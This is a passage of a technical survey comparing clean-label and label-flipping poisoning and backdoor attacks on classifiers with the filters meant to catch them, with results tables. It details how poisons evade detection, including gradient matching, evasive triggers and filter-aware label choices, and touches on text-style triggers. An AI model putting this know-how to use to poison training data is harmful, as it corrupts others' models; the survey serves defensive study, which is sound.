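Peri and colleagues advise setting k to one to two times the size of the largest class. They based this on results for the polytope attack with five poisons and 50 images per class. The vote came close to its best performance at k = 10, twice the number of poisons, and stopped every attack on all eight networks once k exceeded 50. Beyond k = 100, it deleted enough clean images to lower test accuracy slightly, and beyond k = 200 accuracy fell sharply.

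To test the vote on classes of unequal size, they reduced the number of frogs, the class of the target images, while keeping 50 images in each of the other classes and k at 100. The filter began to let attacks through when the number of frogs fell below about 70% of the number of images in each other class.

Suppose only 25 frogs remain. A poisoned ship's 100 nearest neighbours then include at most 25 frogs but may include up to 49 other ships, so "ship" can get the most votes even though all the closest neighbours are frogs. Copying every frog once, as Peri and colleagues recommend for small classes, gives 50 frog votes against at most 49 for "ship".

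With copying, the filter stopped nearly all attacks no matter how few frogs there were, and test accuracy improved by about 8% when frogs were scarce. Only the target's class was small in this experiment. If the poisons' class were small instead, copying would multiply the poisons too.

### Bullseye Polytope against both filters

Aghakhani and colleagues tested centroid distance and the neighbour vote in the same 500-image setting, with 50 targets and eight networks. The table shows the average number of images deleted, with the number of poisons among them in brackets, and the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack.

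| Filter | 5 poisons: deleted | 5 poisons: attack success | 10 poisons: deleted | 10 poisons: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42.5% | 0 | 57.75% |
| Centroid distance, 4% budget | 20 (2.0) | 30.5% | 20 (2.0) | 53.25% |
| Centroid distance, 10% budget | 50 (5.0) | 0.25% | 50 (5.0) | 37.5% |
| Centroid distance, 20% budget | 100 (5.0) | 0.5% | 100 (9.9) | 0.25% |
| Neighbour vote, k = 1 | 36 (3.2) | 20.5% | 39 (4.3) | 49.25% |
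| Neighbour vote, k = 10 | 26 (5.0) | 0% | 28 (6.5) | 26.5% |
| Neighbour vote, k = 22 | 27 (5.0) | 0% | 31 (9.9) | 0.25% |

With five poisons, both filters gave almost full protection, but centroid distance had to delete 50 images and the vote only 26. With ten poisons, the vote had to delete about five more images than before, while centroid distance had to delete up to a fifth of the data.

When there are many poisons, the centroid filter seems to be limited more by its deletion budget than by its distance score. Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that adding poisons makes the filter ineffective, but in their results with ten poisons and a 10% budget, it deleted five ships, all of them poisons. With an 18% budget, it deleted nine ships, of which 8.99 on average were poisons. The distances ranked the poisons almost perfectly, but a filter that can delete only five images from a class can't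 remove ten poisons from it. Because the budget applies to every class, raising it enough to delete one more poison also deletes one more clean image from each of the other nine classes.

With 25 poisons, half of the ship class was poisoned, and deleting 40% of the data lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%. At least five poisons remain after that much deletion, with fewer clean images to offset their effect during training.

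The neighbour vote has no budget, but it is vulnerable to a poor choice of k. With ten poisons and k = 10, other poisons can make up most of a poison's neighbours, and the attack still succeeded 26.5% of the time. At k = 22, slightly more than twice the number of poisons, it almost never succeeded. The same was true of 25 poisons when k was slightly more than twice their number. Setting k = 1 was worse than k = 10 because it deleted more images but fewer poisons. Bullseye Polytope also had its largest advantage over the older convex polytope attack at k = 1. With five poisons, it succeeded 20.5% of the time, compared with 6.75% for the convex polytope attack.

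Peri and colleagues advise setting k to the class size, which is 50 here. A defender who does this is safe up to about 25 poisons, even without knowing how many there are. This assumes the target's class has more images in the dataset than there are poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons passed the vote when the class had fewer images than poisons.

An attacker can also choose a target that belongs to none of the classes. This is a plausible aim, since a real attacker may want to get something past a classifier that was never trained to recognise it. Aghakhani and colleagues used photographs of flowers and tried to make the classifier label them as ships. The training data contained no flowers to outvote the poisons, and with k = 50 the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. The filter stopped it completely only with k above 150, when it deleted more than 70 images, 45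 of them clean.

### Did the attackers try to hide?

None of these attackers took the filters into account. Shafahi et al. and Zhu et al. published their attacks before Peri et al. proposed the neighbour vote as a defence against them, and Aghakhani et al. explicitly assumed that the attacker doesn't know about either filter. The near-perfect detection rates therefore apply to poisons that weren't designed to evade the filters.

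Aghakhani and colleagues point out that an attacker could pack poisons together to win the nearest-neighbour vote, or use them to pull the class centroid towards them. Moving the centroid is easiest in small datasets, which developers often use with a pretrained encoder. If ten of the 50 images in a class are poisons, they contribute a fifth of the average.

The convexity argument still applies to such an attacker. Rearranging the poisons doesn't help if the target must stay inside their polytope and the filter would reject the target if it had their label. The attacker would have to either enlarge the permitted region to include the target, for instance by moving the centroid, or accept poisons that no longer surround the target exactly. The argument doesn't cover the neighbour vote, but Peri and colleagues say that the vote may work less well against poisons that don't cluster near the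 target's class. They call it a baseline for testing stronger attacks.

### Newer tests with more poisons

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still cites the very high detection rates reported by Peri and colleagues. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates in *SAGE*. They used 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and limited how much the attacker could change each pixel on a 0–255 scale. They reused a pretrained encoder, set k to the class size of 5,000 and ran each attack 20 times.

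| Attack | Largest pixel change | Poisons deleted by the vote, of 500 | Attack success without filter | Attack success with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8 | 34 | 15% | 0% |
| Feature collision | 16 | 85 | 25% | 10% |
| Feature collision | 22 | 115 | 35% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 8 | 65 | 100% | 20% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 16 | 176 | 100% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 22 | 219 | 95% | 10% |

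The vote missed more than half of the poisons in every test, and up to 93%. Using too few neighbours can't be the reason, since the vote used 5,000, ten times the number of poisons. With ten classes, a label needs at least 500 of the 5,000 votes to be the most common, and each poison has at most 499 other poisons as neighbours. So every poison that passed must have had clean images of its own class among its neighbours.

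Most of the poisons had not moved far from their class in the filter's feature space. The limit on pixel changes is a likely cause, because the vote caught more poisons when the limit was looser. The feature collision poisons of Peri and colleagues had no such strict limit and contained a faint copy of the target.

It's more surprising that deleting so few poisons stopped so many attacks. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) offer an explanation in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*. Their filter summarizes each image's activations in several layers of a reused encoder, compares the summary with the average for every class, and deletes the image if the nearest class isn't the one on its label. They found that the poisons that affected the decision boundary lay among images of the target's class, while those that stayed among their own class had no effect on it. If the same holds here, the vote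 caught the harmful poisons and missed mostly harmless ones.

De Gaspari and colleagues argue that filters based on last-layer features work only when there are few poisons. Han and colleagues' recall figures are consistent with this, but their attack success figures mostly aren't.

However, the attacks may fail whenever enough poisons are deleted, whichever ones they are. Meta-Sift, another filter in the same comparison, ranks the images by a different method. At the smallest pixel limit, it deleted 70 Bullseye poisons, about as many as the vote, and reduced the attack's success rate to 25%, close to the vote's 20%. We can't tell how much the choice of poisons mattered without a test that deletes the same number at random. The success rates are also rough, because the true rate could easily be 10% even if no attack succeeds in 20 trials.

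Han and colleagues' own filter found nearly all the poisons in each of these six tests, between 490 and 500 on average, and no attack succeeded. It uses an encoder trained on different images and compares each example with 20 images known to be clean (two from each class) and two known to be poisoned. The poisons were apparently easy to recognise by their similarity to one another, even where their neighbours' labels did little to distinguish them. But the defender first has to identify two poisons with certainty, and between 35% and 51% of the images the filter deleted were clean.

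## Which correctly labelled poisons keep an ordinary position in feature space?

A poison has to lie near its target in feature space only if the developer freezes the encoder. When the developer trains the whole network, the poison's features can move away from the target's, as happened with the poisoned frog. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, by at most 16 out of 255 per pixel, and trained an 18-layer network from scratch. Poisons that imitated the target's features succeeded in 1.25% of trials, and a version of Bullseye Polytope in 3.75%. Their own attack, gradient matching, succeeded in 90%, and its poisons look much like ordinary examples of their class even in feature space.

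### Acting through the gradient

Each training example has a gradient, which is a vector with one entry per weight. It gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. The training algorithm averages the gradients in a batch and moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the average.

Suppose an attacker wants the network to label a particular fish "dog". Adding the fish to the training data with that label would probably work, but a person checking the labels could notice it. Gradient matching instead makes small changes to dog photographs until their combined gradient points in the direction that the mislabelled fish's gradient would have had. If g is the gradient of the mislabelled fish and h is the combined gradient of the poisons, the attacker makes

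1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

as small as possible. It is 0 when the two directions agree. A small training step of size η along −h changes the loss on the mislabelled fish by about −η g · h, so fitting the poisons also moves the network towards the wrong answer.

Only the poisons' combined gradient has to match the direction of g. In a network with two weights, suppose g is (0, 1) and two poisons have gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Each gradient points about 72 degrees away from g, but their sum is (0, 2), which has the same direction as g.

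An attacker has less freedom when the encoder is frozen. For the last-layer weights of class i, an example's gradient is (pᵢ − yᵢ) f(x), where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the example's label and 0 for every other class. This gradient is a multiple of the feature vector f(x), so poisons can match the target's gradient only if a weighted sum of their feature vectors points in the same direction as the target's. When all layers are trained, the last layer supplies only part of the gradient, so the poisons can match the overall direction fairly well without resembling the target in feature space.

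The attacker computes the gradients on one fully trained network, but the developer's network starts from random weights. Geiping and colleagues proved that the loss on the mislabelled target still falls at each step if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. They couldn't guarantee the alignment, but in their measurements it stayed positive on average throughout training on poisoned data. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, the attack succeeded 80% of the time when it altered 0.05% of them by at most 8 per pixel.

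### What position-based filters found

Geiping and colleagues compared the distances of poisoned and clean images from their class centroid and found nearly the same distribution for both. The poisons didn't gather near the target either. But the features came from the network trained on the poisons, and even a feature-collision poison can look ordinary after such training. The comparison therefore doesn't show where the images would lie in a clean encoder's feature space.

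They also ran an outlier filter that needed no trusted clean data on CIFAR-10, with 2,000 poisons making up 40% of the attacked class. The filter did hardly better than random deletion. When it deleted 500 images, it caught 248 poisons (12% of the total), compared with an expected 200 (10%) for random deletion. When it deleted 1,000, it caught 467 (23%), compared with an expected 400 (20%).

Deleting a few poisons at random can stop a polytope attack that uses only five from working, but gradient matching seems to work even after much larger losses. In a small test on ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the training data, clean and poisoned, and all five attacks still worked. When they removed 70%, three of the five still worked.

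### Isolated in gradient space

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, argue that a defender doesn't need to find most of the poisons. Starting with 500 gradient-matching poisons, they looked for the smallest subset that could make the attack succeed by itself. When the network was trained from scratch, about 8% of the poisons (roughly 40 images) were enough. They call these the effective poisons, and the other 460 couldn't make the attack succeed without them. For Bullseye Polytope with a frozen encoder, about 90% of the poisons were effective.

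The proposed explanation is that an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly can't bring most images' gradients close to the target's. The few images whose gradients do get close start from different photographs and take different paths during training. Their gradients therefore become unlike those of their own class and unlike one another. In feature space, these images could lie within their own class, within the target's class or between the two, depending on the stage of training.

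The resulting defence, EPIC, runs during training:

1. The defender trains the network on all the data for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs, or passes through the data.
2. For each class, the defender selects a set of representative examples, called medoids, so that every example's gradient is as close as possible to that of some medoid. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
3. The defender assigns each example to the medoid with the closest gradient and deletes every medoid that represents only itself.
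4. Training continues on the rest, and the defender repeats steps 2 and 3 every few epochs.

Computing the full gradient of every example would be slow, so EPIC uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer. With the usual classification loss, this depends only on the last layer's weights and on how the predicted probabilities differ from the label. Suppose the network gives one dog photograph 70% for dog and 30% for cat, and another 70% for dog and 30% for fish. Both have the same loss, so a filter based on loss can't distinguish them, but their gradients generally point in different directions. Yang and colleagues found that deleting the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence removed more clean images and still missed effective poisons.

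The tests used 100 published CIFAR-10 datasets, each with 500 gradient-matching poisons and a pixel limit of 8. The defences included the neighbour vote, spectral signatures and activation clustering, which searches each class for a separate group of feature vectors. None of the defences in the table needs trusted clean data.

| Defence | Attack success, 40 epochs | Test accuracy, 40 epochs | Attack success, 200 epochs | Test accuracy, 200 epochs |
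|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 45% | 95.0% |
| Neighbour vote | 21% | 91.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 10% | 93.0% |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 11% | 90.9% |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.7% | 90.9% | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 1.0% | 87.0% | 0.7% | 87.1% |

The neighbour vote made so little difference that chance could explain it. Spectral signatures helped much more in the longer training run, so feature space may contain some sign of the attack. Yang and colleagues don't report how many effective poisons each filter deleted, so we can't tell whether the filters found the right images or helped just by deleting many images.

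EPIC stopped most attacks but lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 8 percentage points. It also worked against attacks on frozen encoders, reducing Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 86% to 1%. Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that also matches gradients, was harder to stop. Its success rate fell from 79% to 12%, and test accuracy dropped from 94% to 88%.

EPIC needs neither clean data nor a pretrained network, but it assumes that the effective poisons have isolated gradients. An attacker who could give them similar gradients would defeat it, much as tightly grouped poisons defeat a filter for isolated feature vectors. Yang and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computation and weaken the attack, but they didn't test it. The published datasets they used came from attackers who weren't trying to evade EPIC. They also proved that if the deletions change the overall gradient only slightly, training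 proceeds much as it would on the full data. That theorem concerns the model's loss and doesn't guarantee that EPIC deletes the poisons.

More recent work suggests that a defender who already has a few of these poisons can still find others with a frozen encoder. Han and colleagues included gradient matching in their tests. As before, their filter compared each image with known clean and poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons in every test without a trigger, while deleting less than 2% of the training data.

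### When a triggered image has the right label

A backdoor trigger may also make correctly labelled poisons detectable, because the network has to learn something about the trigger for the attack to work. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes two reasons why triggered images often form a separate group within their class. The trigger may affect the features more than everything else in the image does. The network may also learn a separate rule for triggered images, which has little to do with the features it uses for ordinary ones.

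Both reasons apply most clearly to poisons with wrong labels. A fish labelled "dog" has no dog features, so the network can only fit it by using the trigger. A dog image with the trigger and the correct label already has dog features, so the network may fit it without learning much about the trigger. The image then stays among the other dogs, but the backdoor is also weak.

A working backdoor can push correctly labelled poisons away from their class. Suppose dogs lie at +5 and fish at −5 along one feature, with the decision boundary at 0. The trigger must move a fish by more than 5 for the model to classify it as a dog. If it moves dogs by the same amount, the poisoned dogs end up beyond +10, far from the other dogs and even farther from the fish. A neighbour vote would keep them because all their neighbours are dogs, and a filter that compares distances to the class centroids would rate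 them as especially safe. Measuring distance from the dog centroid or searching for the direction of greatest variation could find them.

In the CIFAR-10 tests by Qi and colleagues, correct labels alone didn't hide a clean-label backdoor, and its poisons separated clearly. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. The clean-label poisons scored 0.40, compared with 0.47 for BadNets and 0.26 for an attack that blends a faint image into wrongly labelled photographs. SPECTRE found all 150 clean-label poisons.

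Detection also depends on the dataset and on which images the attacker poisons. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a faint wave pattern. SPECTRE found 99% of the SIG poisons on CIFAR-10 but only 39% on a set of traffic signs. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) describes an attacker who poisons selected images instead of random ones. With the SIG pattern on 10% of one CIFAR-10 class, activation clustering failed to detect the poisons, while spectral signatures and SPECTRE deleted many clean images.

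### Poisons designed not to separate

Qi and colleagues also designed attacks to prevent triggered images from forming a separate group. They put the trigger on images from several classes and left some of these images correctly labelled, so that the trigger alone no longer determined the label. The network had to combine the trigger with the rest of the image to fit both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled images. They also varied the trigger and made it weaker in the training images than in the test images.

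The poisons that carry out this attack have wrong labels, so it isn't strictly a clean-label attack, but it shows how far an attacker can suppress the separation the filters depend on. The table shows the share of poisons each filter found on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. For the two attacks designed to evade detection, it counts only the wrongly labelled poisons.

| Filter | Needs trusted clean data | Clean-label backdoor | Evasive attack, blended trigger | Evasive attack, patch trigger |
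|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | No | 94% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | No | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn, a statistical test for two groups in a class | Yes | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | No | 100% | 7% | 0% |

The clean-label averages of 33% and 67% probably mean that the filter found all the poisons in one or two of the three runs and none in the others. SPECTRE found at least 96% of the poisons from each of the six older attacks in the comparison, but almost none from the evasive attacks, which still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time after filtering and retraining.

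The blended attack that evaded the filters was weaker than the ordinary version, succeeding 77% of the time when no filter was used, compared with 89%. It also needed few poisons to escape detection, and the filters began to find the trigger again when there were about 1,000. Even with 150 poisons, a linear classifier given labels for the poisoned images could still find a difference between their features and those of clean images.

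### What later detectors recovered

The researchers responded with confusion training, which changes the training so that the poisons stand out. The defender trains a network on the suspect data together with a small trusted set whose labels are random. The defender weights the random labels heavily, so the network can't learn what ordinary dogs or fish look like. The trusted images don't contain the trigger, so the random labels don't break the link between trigger and label. The defender then treats the examples whose labels the network still predicts correctly as suspicious.

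With this method, Qi and colleagues found about 96% of the poisons in both evasive attacks on CIFAR-10, while flagging about 3% of the clean images. On traffic signs, they found 94% of the poisons in one attack and 98% in the other. They also found all the poisons in the clean-label attacks they tested. The method doesn't use position in feature space, so it doesn't depend on the poisons forming a group there.

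SPECTRE also did much better in the second study than in the first. On CIFAR-10 it found 90% of the blended poisons and 78% of the patch poisons, although it found none of either on the traffic signs. The second study used a different default network, and SPECTRE flagged 2% of the clean images instead of 0.5%, so the settings may explain much of the gap. These attacks therefore do not always keep detection rates near zero, as they did in the first study.

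Confusion training needs a trusted clean set, which for CIFAR-10 ranged from 250 to 2,000 images. Clean-label poisons make such a set harder to collect from public data. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons with altered images and correct labels. They also cite evidence that five defences relying on trusted data failed when less than 1% of that data was poisoned. Defenders who take their own photographs avoid this problem.

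*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) instead uses CLIP, a pretrained model that relates images to text, to separate suspicious images. In tests on SIG patterns with varying strength and missing pieces, the defence caught most of the strongly marked poisons but missed many of the weakly marked ones. As with gradient matching, the share of poisons found can understate how well a defence removes the harmful ones.

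### Malware with ordinary-looking values

Attackers who target malware classifiers face a similar trade-off between making a trigger strong and making it inconspicuous. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that use measured properties of a Windows program to decide whether it is malicious. The attacker sets certain properties of harmless programs to chosen values, and these programs, correctly labelled as harmless, are the poisons. If the classifier learns to associate those values with harmless programs, malware with the same values can be classified as harmless.

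The researchers kept the choice of properties fixed and varied only the values. They poisoned 1% of the data, using harmless programs that already resembled malware. They then tried to find the poisons with Isolation Forest, a filter that needs no trusted clean data. It splits the data at random and flags examples that take only a few splits to isolate. The filter works directly on 32 selected properties because the classifier is a set of decision trees and has no feature layer like a neural network's.

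| Trigger values | Attack success, 2018 data | Poisons found, 2018 data | Attack success, 2024 data | Poisons found, 2024 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Values near the top of the usual range | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% |
| Values that often occur together | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% |
| Values typical of harmless programs | 43% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

Rare values gave a strong backdoor, but the filter found every poison. More ordinary values hid most of the poisons, sometimes while barely weakening the attack. The other two filters, based on spectral signatures and on clustering, mostly showed the same pattern. The spectral signatures filter found 59% to 98% of the poisons for the most conspicuous kinds of trigger, but only 1% to 10% for those in the second and third rows.

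Utomo and colleagues measured attack success before filtering, so the figures in the table don't show how often each attack would survive the filter. They also changed only the recorded properties and didn't build programs with those values. Some combinations of values may be difficult to produce in a working program.

### Combining several signs in vehicle networks

A clean-label poison can also look extreme. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, studied vehicles that jointly train a model to recognise false safety messages, such as those reporting an incorrect speed or position. The attacker gives some honest messages feature values typical of the most extreme false ones but keeps their "benign" label. The model then learns to accept false messages with those values.

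The defence scores how suspicious each message labelled "benign" is by combining five measures. The measure with the most weight is the difference between the message's squared distances from the benign average and the malicious average, after dividing each feature by its standard deviation within the class. The others are the number of extreme values, the labels of the 11 nearest neighbours, the training loss and the number of near-identical messages. The defender relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious and may delete others.

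In the experiments, attack success stayed low as more vehicles were attacked, and accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed. The attack wasn't designed to evade the defence, and copying the same extreme values into many messages makes the poisons easy to find by position and by duplication. Sagduyu and colleagues don't test the five signs separately, so it isn't clear how much the distance score contributes.

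The defence needs no separate trusted set because each vehicle calculates the class averages from its own labelled messages. On an attacked vehicle, those messages include the poisons. The vehicle also has to run the defence before sharing its model, and an attacker with full control of the vehicle could prevent this.

### Style as a trigger in text

In text, a trigger can be a style of writing instead of a particular word. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) reports tests of 12 such clean-label triggers on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. One defence was CUBE, which needs no trusted clean texts. It clusters the training texts by their features in a language model and removes those outside the main cluster.

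CUBE reduced attack success from between 84% and 99.6% to 22% or less for eight of the triggers, including one that imitated the style of the Bible and one that imitated the style of tweets. It made little difference for the other four, and one of those attacks succeeded 91% of the time with or without the filter. These results are consistent with CUBE removing nearly all the poisons when they form their own cluster and very few when they don't, but attack success rates alone can't confirm this.

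## Does it matter which model supplies the features?

Several of the filters described so far, including spectral signatures and SPECTRE, take their features from a network that the defender has trained on the suspect data. This is circular, because if some photographs of trucks are labelled "deer", the network learns to place them among the real deer. A filter that looks for images that don't fit in with the deer will then miss them.

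A frozen encoder doesn't have this problem because it wasn't trained on the labels in question. Dey and Islam measured how much difference that makes, using an attack that corrupts only the labels.

### A backdoor made of wrong labels

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, planted backdoors by changing only the labels of training images. They considered, for example, a developer who pays crowdworkers to label photographs. In their attack, FLIP, the attacker first trains a network on images that contain the trigger, which gives it an ordinary backdoor. The attacker then works out which labels on the unaltered images would change a new network's weights in nearly the same way. A network trained with those labels responds to the trigger even though none of its training images contain it. Gradient matching uses a similar idea but alters the images instead of the labels.

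The attack works much better with more wrong labels. With a faint wave pattern as the trigger, 150 wrong labels among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 made the network classify 12% of marked trucks as deer. With 500 the figure was 87%, and with 1,000 it was 99.4%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two percentage points. A trigger of three altered pixels worked much less well, reaching only 30% with 1,500 wrong labels. Label flipping isn't a clean-label attack, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes, but it leaves no strange-looking images.

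When Jha and colleagues plotted the features, the relabelled images had begun to merge with the target class, but detection was still possible. With 1,500 wrong labels, the attack still worked 86% of the time after activation clustering and 79% after spectral signatures, but only 1.7% after SPECTRE.

### The same scores on four sets of features

Dey and Islam kept the wrong labels and the scores fixed and changed only the features. They used FLIP with 1,500 wrong labels to attack a small image classifier, a ResNet-32, and took features from four sources:

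- the attacked network itself, trained on the poisoned labels
- a network of the same design trained on the correct labels, as a control
- a smaller and a larger version of DINOv2, a public image encoder that learned from web images without labels

In the dog-to-cat attack, which aims to make the network classify marked dogs as cats, the neighbour vote had an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned network's features, hardly better than guessing. It reached 0.967 on the smaller DINOv2 and 0.995 on the control. The table shows the AUPRC for the neighbour vote and for a centroid margin with trimmed centroids. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of 0.03.

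| Source of the features | Neighbour vote, truck to deer | Neighbour vote, dog to cat | Centroid margin, truck to deer | Centroid margin, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Network trained on correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Larger DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

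The control rules out the explanation that a small classifier's features are unsuitable for finding wrong labels. But that network had learned the correct label of every image the filter then checked, so finding the wrong labels took little more than comparing them with the network's predictions. A network trained on correct labels for *other* images would have been a fairer comparison. The control also wouldn't work as a defence, because a defender who already has the correct labels doesn't need the filter.

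The table only partly supports Dey and Islam's conclusion that the feature space decides the result and the choice of score matters much less. No score worked well on the poisoned features, but on the frozen features the choice of score mattered about as much as the change of features. In the dog-to-cat attack, switching the neighbour vote from the poisoned features to those of the smaller DINOv2 raised AUPRC from 0.05 to 0.35, and then replacing the vote with the centroid margin raised it to 0.73.

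Frozen features also don't help every kind of filter. Activation clustering looks for a separate group within a class, regardless of whether the images match their label. In the "cat" class, its AUROC fell from 0.903 on the poisoned network's features to 0.122 on DINOv2's. Dey and Islam argue that it fell because the poisoned network creates the separate group as it learns the backdoor, and a frozen encoder never learns it. On DINOv2's features, the method split the class into two nearly equal halves. An AUROC so far below 0.5 suggests that most of the mislabelled dogs were in the half it treated as normal.

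### The price of finding 90% of the wrong labels

Dey and Islam worked out how many clean images each filter deletes if it has to catch at least 90% of the wrong labels. In the truck-to-deer attack, the centroid margin on frozen features deleted 1,419 images, of which 69 were clean. SPECTRE, on the poisoned network's features, deleted 10,000 images, of which 8,555 were clean. Activation clustering deleted 8,630 clean images, and spectral signatures deleted 11,145.

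Most of this gap comes from how SPECTRE's deletions were spread across the classes. Its scores aren't comparable between classes, so Dey and Islam deleted the same share of every class. The attack had labelled 1,209 images of other things "deer", about a fifth of all the images with that label. Removing most of them meant deleting about a fifth of each of the other nine classes too. Deleting 10,000 images when only 1,500 are poisons removes at least 8,500 clean ones, even if the ranking is perfect.

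SPECTRE's original procedure starts by trying to identify the attacked class, and a correct identification would avoid most of the loss of clean images. Dey and Islam's results for the dog-to-cat attack support this. When they specified which class to search, SPECTRE found 83% of the wrong labels and removed 1,739 clean images, fairly close to the 2,082 that the centroid margin removed to find 90%. When they didn't specify the class, SPECTRE found only 85% even after deleting half of every class.

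### What remains after retraining

A defender can't set the threshold at 90% recall, because that requires knowing which labels are wrong. For the retraining tests, Dey and Islam therefore used the neighbour vote to decide how many images to remove. They counted the images for which more than half of the 20 nearest neighbours had a different label, then deleted the same number of images, choosing those with the highest centroid margins. This removed 2,981 images for truck to deer and 2,728 for dog to cat, or about 6% and 5% of the data.

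| Attack | Images an attacker could relabel without failing the vote | Attack success, no filter | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The filter removed the truck-to-deer backdoor completely. Accuracy on ordinary images recovered from 89.5% to 92.2%, close to the 92.6% of a network trained on correct labels. SPECTRE left the backdoor with a success rate of 1.0%, but accuracy after 10,000 deletions was only 90.9%. In the dog-to-cat attack, SPECTRE made the same number of deletions and left a success rate of 51%.

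The second column of the table counts the images of the first class that have at least half their neighbours in the second class. The count is 0 for trucks among deer and 265 for dogs among cats. Dey and Islam propose using this count to predict whether the filter will remove an attack. It is zero for 29 of the 90 possible pairs of classes, but they trained networks for only one of those. Among the three other pairs, the count made no visible difference to the final result. It also requires the correct labels, so a defender can't calculate it reliably for a suspect dataset.

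The frozen encoder takes little time to run. Passing all the images through the smaller DINOv2 took 8% as long as training the classifier once. With SPECTRE, the defender has to train the classifier on the poisoned data first and then again on what is left, which roughly doubles the total time.

### Why a better detection score can leave a worse model

Dey and Islam also tested Confident Learning, a standard method that finds label errors from a classifier's predicted probabilities. On the frozen features in the dog-to-cat attack, its AUROC was 0.959, slightly above the centroid margin's 0.951. But when each filter deleted 2,728 images, the attack still succeeded on the retrained network 67% of the time with Confident Learning and 26% with the centroid margin. The centroid margin had the higher AUPRC (0.727 against 0.353), so AUPRC ranked the two filters correctly and AUROC did not.

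AUROC gives no extra weight to the top of the list, where the deletions happen, so it can score a worse filter above a better one. Suppose a dataset has 1,500 poisons and 48,500 clean images. One filter puts 1,350 poisons at the very top and scatters the other 150 at random through the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. The other puts 2,000 clean images first, followed by all the poisons, which gives 0.959. If the defender deletes 2,000 images, the first filter removes about 90% of the poisons and the second removes none.

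AUPRC didn't perfectly predict attack success after retraining either. A version of the neighbour vote that takes the neighbours' similarity into account scored higher than the plain vote on both measures in both attacks, but after retraining the attacks succeeded about three percentage points more often than with the plain vote. That difference may be chance, since repeated training runs with the centroid margin in the dog-to-cat attack varied by a similar amount. The gap of about 40 points between Confident Learning and the centroid margin is much harder to explain by chance.

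### An attacker who knows the filter

The ranking of the filters changed when the attacker could calculate the defender's scores. Dey and Islam gave this attacker the defender's encoder and scoring code, and allowed only wrong labels that scored below a chosen limit. In the dog-to-cat attack, when the attacker targeted the centroid margin, that filter found 1.4% of the wrong labels. The neighbour vote, which had done worse in the ordinary tests, found 58.5% of the same labels.

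This comparison favours the vote, because the attacker was trying to evade the other filter. It is more telling that 579 wrong labels could stay below the same limit with the centroid margin, but only 5 could with the neighbour vote. A dog labelled "cat" passes a strict vote only if nearly all its neighbours are cats, which is true of few dogs.

Dey and Islam then retrained the network three times for each combination of attacker and filter, deleting 5% of the data. Against the attacker who evaded the centroid margin, the centroid margin filter found 28% of the wrong labels, and the attack still succeeded 24.2% of the time. The neighbour vote found 45% of them, but the attack still succeeded 22.2% of the time, a difference too small to separate from chance. Against an attacker who evaded the vote, switching to the centroid margin raised the attack's success rate slightly, from 13.8% to 15.8%.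 So using a filter that the attacker didn't expect brought no clear benefit.

They take this as a sign that finding more poisons eventually stops reducing attack success. The evidence is thin because evading the filters had already weakened the attacks. Without any filter, they would have succeeded only four or five percentage points more often, whereas the ordinary attack succeeds 95% of the time. The results of Jha and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for such a plateau. In the truck-to-deer attack, reducing the number of wrong labels from 1,500 to 1,000 hardly changes the success rate, but reducing it from 500 to 150 cuts the success rate from 87% to 12%. A filter that removes a third of the poisons may therefore achieve almost nothing if enough of the useful ones remain.

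A real attacker could probably do better than this one, who chose which images to relabel but not their new labels. Dey and Islam didn't rerun FLIP's search to account for the filter, so they don't claim that their filter would resist a stronger attack.

### An encoder that already recognises the images

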